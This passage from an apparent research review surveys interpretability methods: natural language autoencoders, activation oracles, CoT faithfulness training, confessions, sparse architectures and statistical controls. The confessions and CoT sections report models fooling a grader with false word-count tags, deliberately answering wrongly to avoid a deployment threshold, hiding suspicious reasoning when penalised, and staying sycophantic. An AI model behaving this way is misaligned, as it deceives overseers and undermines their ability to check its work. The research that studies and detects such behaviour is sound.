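Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding true claims, with another model as the judge. Doing this throughout training led to descriptions that contained fewer false claims, mainly because they were vaguer. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the one trained with this reward wrote "likely university setting". Adding the reward only in a short final phase of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little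 extra vagueness.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description with no false details could still be wrong about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description that first says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then says the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If someone replaced the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of which claim was true.

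In the triangle example, one description of the activation at the answer might be "the total 32, copied from the prompt" and another "the total 32, found by adding the sides". If the activation mainly encodes the number, a model could reconstruct it about equally well from either description, although only one correctly explains the answer. The true description would allow a better reconstruction only if the activation also encoded where the number came from.

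Results from Bazzani and Mossing support the objection. They asked Qwen3-8B for immediate answers to mathematics problems and checked whether the NLA's descriptions named a plausible method of solution. The descriptions got better at this early in training and later got worse, even as the reconstruction continued to improve. An explanation that identifies the right causes should also help predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?*, which they cite, found that NLAs did not improve these predictions compared with reading the transcript alone.

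The steering experiments are the best reply to the objection because they test a description by its effect on the model. Šekrst and Geld accept that editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rebuilt activation and the rhyme. But they argue that the evidence about the state's role came from steering the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. They are right, so a good score does not show that descriptions are accurate when nobody has tested them by steering.

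The steering evidence is also limited because a push towards "mouse" might work even at a token where the model had no plan to write "rabbit". A stricter test is to replace the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse", provided the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The description of the rhyme therefore has good causal support in Haiku and weaker support in Opus.

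In the reward experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered which numbers the model chose, so steering did more than promote the edited word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added direction may act like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment can't settle whether the state is a belief, but information about the reward affected the choice, which matters more for explaining the output.

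Šekrst and Geld propose making such tests routine. A researcher would edit a clause about what the state does and check whether the rebuilt activation changes. If the activation stays the same, the score doesn't support the clause, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and compare the result with what the clause predicts. They add that an independent check is hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, the cases where auditors most want NLAs.

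### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own, so it can give a correct answer that tells us nothing about the target model. Li and colleagues tested this on questions used in earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA answered 64% correctly on average from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes answered 38%. An ordinary Llama given only the text also scored 64%. These questions therefore can't show whether a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input.

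The verbalizer may simply be recovering the input text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model. Llama answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for the LatentQA verbalizer. On questions about athletes' sports, Llama scored 76% and the verbalizer 84%.

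They then trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on facts about invented people. In the first version, each person's country, food and so on matched what their name would suggest. The second version shuffled these facts, and the third used made-up names and made-up facts. The table shows how often the LatentQA verbalizer gave the right answer from the target's activations.

| What the target model learned | Country | Favourite food | Favourite sport |
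|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the name | 72% | 19% | 29% |
| Shuffled facts | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| Made-up names and facts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer's answers were apparently guesses based on the names. In a reversed test, where the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts and the target had not, the verbalizer still gave the food from those facts 45% of the time. Some of these matches could be chance, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible values. But a verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned should have done no better than chance.

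Activation oracles do better in the secret-word game. The word never appears in the text, and the rest of the oracle's input is the same for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time without the activations. Torrielli and colleagues found that four oracles were right in 17% to 65% of trials, depending on the method. An oracle can therefore read something from the activations that is not in the text. But the task favours the oracle, because the secrets are ordinary words and the oracle shares most of its weights with the target model.

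NLAs can also describe activations that no text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in the analogy king − man + woman = queen. Across four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the answer ("queen" in this example), and almost none named the subtracted word ("man"). In analogies where the NLA never mentioned the answer when given the third word's activation alone, it still did so 77% to 82% of the time when given the combined activation. The descriptions therefore closely follow the activation's direction, which is good evidence that they identify what it represents, though it does not show what the model uses it for.

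Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can also make information easier to use. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a passage was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information could be found without the descriptions.

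### Vague answers and misplaced confidence

A researcher can ask an oracle directly about a suspicion, but the oracle may guess the answer from the question. If someone asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without reading the activation. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian without any such prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered their own oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, invented an unrelated story about a memorable brand name.

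*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found similar problems when it tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for the Qwen3 models on safety tasks unlike their training. The answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. According to Torrielli and colleagues, about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby text, so it can recover that text from the activation and paraphrase it, which is a simpler explanation for many of the apparent successes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changed the training data to discourage this paraphrasing, and reports modest but significant reductions in vagueness and hallucination.

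An oracle would still be useful if its confidence showed when to trust it. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways of measuring confidence in the secret-word game, with 6,000 trials per method for each of four oracles. The simplest is to have the oracle state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Another is to sample 20 answers and use the share that agree. A third gives the oracle the list of 20 possible words and calculates the probability it assigns to each. The table gives each measure's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 50% is no better than guessing.

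| Oracle | Correct, free answer | AUROC, written number | AUROC, agreement | Correct, with word list | AUROC, with word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 51.6% | 82.9% | 64.6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 40.4% | 85.1% | 53.3% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 50.0% | 72.4% | 59.0% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 53.1% | 88.7% | 55.0% | 95.9% |

The confidence a model writes down is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. Gemma-2-9B wrote 100 almost every time, although only 21.7% of its answers were right. In one pair of trials with the secret word "blue", Qwen3.6-27B wrote 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, while the agreement measure gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

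The word list helps because an oracle answering freely can give a generic word. Most wrong free answers were words like "secret" or "password" that weren't among the 20 candidates. With the list, at least 90% of the answers in each oracle's more confident half were correct. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates. For that case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement between samples to decide which answers to check first.

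### The cost of reading a transcript

NLAs take a lot of computation to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard a transcript of that length as roughly the practical limit. For longer transcripts, auditors have to choose which parts to examine and may miss a thought that appears only briefly.

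Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. Whether this works depends on how long the information persists. In the secret-word game, the signal for the word is strongest at the start of the model's reply, so wider windows made the word harder to find. When Qwen3-8B invented a record that a broken tool could not retrieve, wider windows made signs of the invention easier to find, until the windows were longer than the invented passage.

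## Can models be trained or designed to be easier to explain?

Probes, attribution graphs and verbalizers are tools for inspecting a finished model. Researchers can also change the model, either by training it to describe itself more accurately or by designing it so that its computation is easier to follow.

### Training a model on experiments about itself

Ordinary training never compares what a model writes about itself with what it does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added that comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a model, wrote each result as a short sentence, and trained a copy of the model to produce that sentence when asked about the experiment.

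| Question for the copy | Source of the right answer | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this feature? | Published labels for the features of an SAE | City names |
| Would replacing this activation change the output? | Activation patching between prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of" | It changes to Italy |
| Would removing this hint change the answer? | Running a multiple-choice question with and without the hint | It changes to B |

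A feature label describes only what the feature responds to, while the patching and hint answers report what happened when the researchers changed something. The original model stays fixed, so the copy learns to describe the original rather than itself in its current form.

The researchers also asked whether a model describes itself better than another model could. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same results about Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each predicted the result exactly.

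| Explainer | Patching | Hint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The training works. Without it, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the hint had changed the answer in about half.

Qwen's lead over Llama is harder to interpret. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself, because both have the same factual knowledge. Llama has to infer what Qwen has learned. The copy could therefore predict more accurately than Llama without using any information about how the hint acted inside the network.

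The feature descriptions are also evidence against a special kind of self-knowledge. When a trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B described that model's features, a judge gave its descriptions an average of 76.2 out of 100. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, scored about the same (77.0), and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more closely their activations resembled the target's. The copy's advantage seems to come from an internal format that closely related models share.

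An explainer trained this way inherits the faults of the experiments behind its training data. If a patch changed an output by switching on a dormant pathway, the explainer learns to report that effect too. Li and colleagues recommend checking its descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. The explainer may be most useful for saving time. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71–89% of its final scores, so researchers could label a few features carefully and have it describe the rest.

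### Rewarding a CoT for the predictions it allows

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's CoT during training if it helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Suppose a model reads the triangle prompt with the false line and answers 32, but would answer 30 without that line. The simulator sees the CoT and must predict the answer to the prompt without the line. A CoT stating that the model followed the line helps the simulator predict 30, while one presenting 32 as the result of an addition misleads it.

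When a CoT misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to state openly that the cue influenced the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful CoTs more probable and the failed ones less so:

loss = −R log p(successful CoT and answer) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(failed CoT and answer))

The weight R depends on whether the CoT helped or harmed the simulator compared with seeing the answer alone.

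To score the result, Hase and Potts use the simulator as a monitor for the influence of cues:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A model that reported being influenced by a cue in every answer would score 0, because the monitor would flag all the uninfluenced answers too. Training raised GPT-OSS 120B's score by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions. On problems of logical entailment, the share of influenced answers the monitor detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

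In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last donut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model wrote that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, then added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered no. Training made the model mention its sycophancy in the CoT but did not remove it.

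The model may have learned a formula, since the rewriting instructions call for this kind of admission. Its low rate of false alarms shows that it has at least learned when the formula applies. The skill carries over to cues that were not used in training, but not to cues that argue against an option, such as a code comment marking an answer as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favour an option, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that argue against one.

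Questions without planted cues are a more important test, because most questions whose answers people want explained contain none. Hase and Potts had a language model write related questions, such as one about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. They trained separately for this task, because the skill learned from cues did not transfer to it. On entailment problems, reading the CoT improved the simulator's accuracy over seeing the answer alone by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points after. On one set of ethics questions, the benefit rose from 1.5 to 3 points. On another set, and on legal questions, predictions improved only because the model's answers became more predictable. Predictions did not improve on general knowledge questions.

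Even a CoT that earns the full reward may misdescribe the computation, because a prediction test cannot distinguish between two processes that give the same answers. Barez and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt by Tanneru and colleagues, who penalised inconsistent reasoning during training and found that, on complex problems, models often went back to plausible explanations that did not describe what caused their answers.

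### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a report that a model writes after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A reward model scores the report for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting a violation. This design is meant to avoid the effect Baker and colleagues found, where penalising suspicious reasoning taught models to hide it.

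In one test, a version of GPT-5 Thinking had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It got the counts wrong but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess could be higher. For example, if it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

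A model could learn to write confessions that satisfy the judge but aren't true. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier than fooling the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. Denying this afterwards might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that confesses can show exactly how it cheated, which the judge can easily check. Confessing earns more reward on average if the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time.

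They tested this with the word-count task and a judge that was poor at counting. During training, the model's answers tricked the judge more and more often, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. However, subtle tampering may not be as easy to confirm as a wrong word count once someone points it out. If the judge would notice the tampering once in 1,000 cases but misunderstand an honest account of it once in 20, the model would get more reward by not confessing.

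In one test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After a later training run, its confessions on this test appeared to get worse. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly give its reason, which was to stay under the threshold.

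In a first comparison, Barak and colleagues found that confessions were also often less useful than CoTs for detecting the influence of a hint or a bias. Confessions can still be useful when the CoT is not, because they work even when the model answers without writing any reasoning.

### Leaving the calculation to a program

Training of this kind improves the description but leaves the network as hard to read as before. According to Barez and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards.

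An early way of applying this to language models was to make part of the reasoning run outside the network. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate a question into a program or another formal language, and an ordinary solver then computed the answer. For the triangle, the model might write:

c = √(5² + 12²)

perimeter = 5 + 12 + c

The solver returns 30. Anyone can rerun the program, and changing 12 to another number changes the answer as the program specifies. The step from program to answer is therefore faithful by design.

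A language model's translation of a question into a program is as opaque as its other outputs. If the prompt contains the false line, the model might write "perimeter = 32". The program would show that the figure was not calculated, which the original CoT did not reveal, but it would not show why the model copied it. *Logic-LM* (2023), a successor by Pan and colleagues, returns the solver's error messages to the model so that it can correct its translation, but a program can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. Many questions, such as whether it was wrong to eat the donut, have no useful translation into a program.

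### Setting most weights to zero

Another approach is to simplify the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model has less scope to spread a concept over many neurons.

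The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple coding tasks. They replaced as many parts as possible with their average activations while keeping performance on the task at a fixed level. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or single channels) and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The main components have only 41 connections across the whole network, including the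 9 used here.

In a second task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. Its circuit estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average, so the model would close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an error nobody had noticed is a much harder test of an explanation than fitting known answers.

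These were among three tasks that the researchers chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day to interpret. The bracket circuit is also more complicated than the short description suggests. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description add another 1,217. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

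Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with "bridges", which translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. The sparse model is a stand-in, like the replacement models behind attribution graphs, so any explanation taken from it needs testing on the dense model.

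A constraint can also move the difficulty to another part of the network. SoLU, an earlier design, uses an activation function that encourages each neuron to respond to a single concept. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its main limitation is that superposition still occurs through the step that rescales activations.

### Thinning out attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a finished model and remove most of the links through which its tokens exchange information. They add a gate to every link:

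gate(i, j) = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), otherwise 0

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the vectors an attention head compares to set how much information position i takes from position j. If the gate is 0, no information passes from j to i. Further training closes as many gates as possible while holding the model's prediction loss at a chosen target. Only 0.22% of gates stayed open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B.

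In a test where GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, 9 attention heads accounted for 90% of the preference for the right letter in a sparse version of the model, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across all the tasks, the sparse version's circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

This helps explain why information moved between tokens, whereas attribution graphs show only that it did. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small" to five attention heads, compared with more than forty in the original model. They could then check what made those heads attend to "large", and found features for both "opposite" and "large".

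However, a readable circuit in a thinned model is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the two may reach the same answers differently. Draye and colleagues also trained two tiny transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on open attention links. The penalised model attends to the digits it has to add, and then to the carry if there is one. The other gets the same sums right with its attention spread over all the tokens. The method also leaves the feed-forward blocks dense, and the researchers trained on short texts of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

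### Routing the answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer whose units stand for concepts people have named in advance, and the model's output depends on those units. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built models with such layers to classify and generate text. But no list of concepts covers everything, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a bottleneck may discard information the task needs.

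Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid this loss by adding channels for whatever the list leaves out. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes from the company Guide Labs. They first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and had a program label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Just before the model scores the possible tokens, it splits its activation h into three parts:

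h = k + u + ε

score(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + ε · W(y)

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. W(y) is the list of weights that the model uses to score token y. Each labelled concept therefore adds a definite amount, positive or negative, to the score of each token.

This breakdown is exact, as Madsen and colleagues stress, but only because ε is defined as whatever k and u leave over, so any choice of k and u would give an exact breakdown. It is informative only if much of the score comes from the labelled concepts. Training discourages the model from relying on ε, but the published measure of success counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so a model could do well on that measure even if most of its score came from unlabelled concepts.

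A name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct, but a reader would think only sports had contributed. The bottleneck also covers only the last step, because an ordinary transformer computes how active each concept is. In the triangle case, the bottleneck might show that a concept for arithmetic raised the score of 32, but the reader would still not know whether the model added the sides or copied the total. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

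### The price in capability

The main objection to Rudin's position is that readable models perform worse. The performance loss depends on how much of the network the design makes readable.

| Design | What a reader can follow | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Single neurons and weights, on simple coding tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a dense model of similar ability |
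| Sparse attention added afterwards | Which tokens and heads pass information on | Prediction loss rises from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2, and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B |
| Concept bottleneck (Steerling-8B) | How much each labelled concept adds to a token's score | 4% of the parameters; average benchmark results within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times the computation |

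The Steerling comparison does not isolate the bottleneck's effect on performance, because the other models also differ in their training data and design. Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens a block at a time rather than strictly from left to right. In smaller but fairer experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained matched models with and without the bottleneck, over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that it shifted the rate of improvement by only a small, fixed amount. They conclude that the performance lost to interpretability does not grow with scale. The result probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since the concept library takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this holds back the smallest models and makes the larger ones look better by comparison.

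Rudin's argument is strongest where a readable model can do the whole task. If a short formula predicts loan defaults from a dozen facts about the applicant as well as a language model does, a bank has little reason to use the language model and then try to explain it. No such substitute exists for open-ended work with text. The designs that need little extra compute explain one part of a language model's computation, and the design that comes closest to explaining all of it needs too much compute to scale. Gao and colleagues could not keep their circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones. They suggest building sparse counterparts only for narrow kinds of behaviour that matter for safety, such as deception or refusal.

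## How can an internal explanation be shown to be true?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found activity in parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to depend on the photographs. It tested so many places that some passed by chance, and it did not correct for this.

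*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, SAEs, circuits and causal abstraction can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. A labelled feature or a circuit diagram, like a CoT, can therefore be convincing but wrong.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

One experiment in the paper deliberately repeats the statistical error from the salmon study. The researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They correlated the main patterns of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive, and some of the correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold. Running 1,000 tests at that threshold should produce about 50 false positives, and a standard correction removes most of them.

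The correction does not help when the effect is large. In an experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes at every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing. But their results were not statistically distinguishable, at any layer, from those of probes on 100 copies with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own numbers, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews.

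The comparison with random networks gives a simple test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8 ÷ 101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below that limit if none of them matches the trained one.

A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, but training may not have put it there. The researchers also trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small open model. Probes on the model's initial table of token numbers explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to 38% after layers with random weights, but rose slightly after the trained layers. By the last layers, probes on the trained model predicted locations clearly better than probes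 on the random one, so the model does learn something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE, then used the label to judge which tokens activate the feature. At the largest size, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained one, although the gap was wider at the smallest sizes. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Since a label can be correct even for a random network, a good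 label score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

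They then trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well labels fitted their features, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of editing specific facts, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. One restricted version was not fully random, because each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees during training. Even so, the differences are so small that the usual scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the model's real features.

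### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view, an explanation is a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Researchers have to declare which questions it should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow (such as circuits or linear probes), and how they measure a wrong answer:

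error(explanation) = average over the questions of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. In the triangle example, the explanation might be that the model copies the total from the prompt, and the questions might ask what the model would answer if the false line ended in a different total. If the explanation predicts 18 of 20 answers correctly, its error is 10%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, and researchers should also report that range.

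An estimate can go wrong in several ways. Researchers may have too little data or run too many tests. The explanations they allow may all fit poorly. They may measure something other than what they claim, as when they treat a successful probe as evidence that the network computes the property it detects. Several incompatible explanations may also fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents this as the deepest problem because more data of the same kind does not solve it.

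According to the paper, many improvements to the field's methods so far, such as limits on how complex a probe can be, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. This answers the objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses and does not claim to have tested them.

### Many explanations for one tiny network

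Several explanations can fit even a very small network. Suppose a network receives an input of 0 or 1, copies it to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Disabling either unit leaves the output correct for both inputs, so the circuits containing A alone, B alone, and both units all have perfect faithfulness scores. Choosing the smallest circuit would keep only A or only B and discard the complete explanation.

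If the researcher instead gives the network the input 0 but sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, and self-repair makes backup routes hard to detect.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of 536 per circuit. They also tried to match two algorithms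 for XOR to the neurons, and found that both matched with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

These totals overstate the disagreement because they count the same algorithm twice if it fits two different sets of neurons, and with only six hidden neurons many of the circuits must overlap. Yet two different algorithms passed the strictest test in common use. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five also raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so these results do not show how many explanations would fit one of them.

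Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Either one-unit circuit perfectly predicts the two-unit network's normal output. But an engineer who relies on the circuit containing A, and disables A to stop the network from outputting 1, will not succeed.

### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm by matching its variables to parts of a network's activations. Distributed alignment search restricts the match to linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction of this kind, the test can succeed for any algorithm that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

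1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

As a rough example, suppose a researcher wants to show that a network finds the perimeter of a triangle by first computing the hypotenuse. Each triangle produces a different activation, so a flexible enough map can identify the triangle from its activation and look up the hypotenuse. When the researcher replaces a hypotenuse of 13 with one of 5, the map can produce an activation that makes the network output 22, as the algorithm predicts. The network then passes the test even though the map did the calculation.

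The fifth assumption excludes random networks, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm first determines the order of the names. A non-linear map matched this algorithm to Pythia models with random weights at 100% interchange accuracy. In the 410-million-parameter version, a complex enough map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

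Most of this success disappeared when the researchers tested the map on names that were not in its training data. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from examples will work on new ones.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction, a framework Geiger helped to develop. They say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that this class should depend on the purpose of the explanation. Linear maps have been enough in work on arithmetic, factual recall and many other tasks. As of August 2025, they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map, although some variables in small networks trained for a single task do. They also argue that researchers should approach these questions through generalisation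 and prediction.

Testing whether a map generalises is a better defence against false matches than requiring it to be linear. Requiring linearity means assuming that models store information linearly, and it still allows some false matches, since Sutter and colleagues found linear maps whose interchange accuracy exceeded the network's own accuracy on the task. Testing on new names does not depend on that assumption, and it exposed the non-linear map.

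### Controls, new cases and second methods

As a control, researchers can use a network with fully random weights, randomise a single layer, shuffle the labels a probe learns from, or use a copy of the network from early in training. Each control tests something different. Randomising one layer, for example, tests whether that layer contributed anything. Several of these controls need no retraining and little computation, so computing requirements are rarely a good reason to leave them out.

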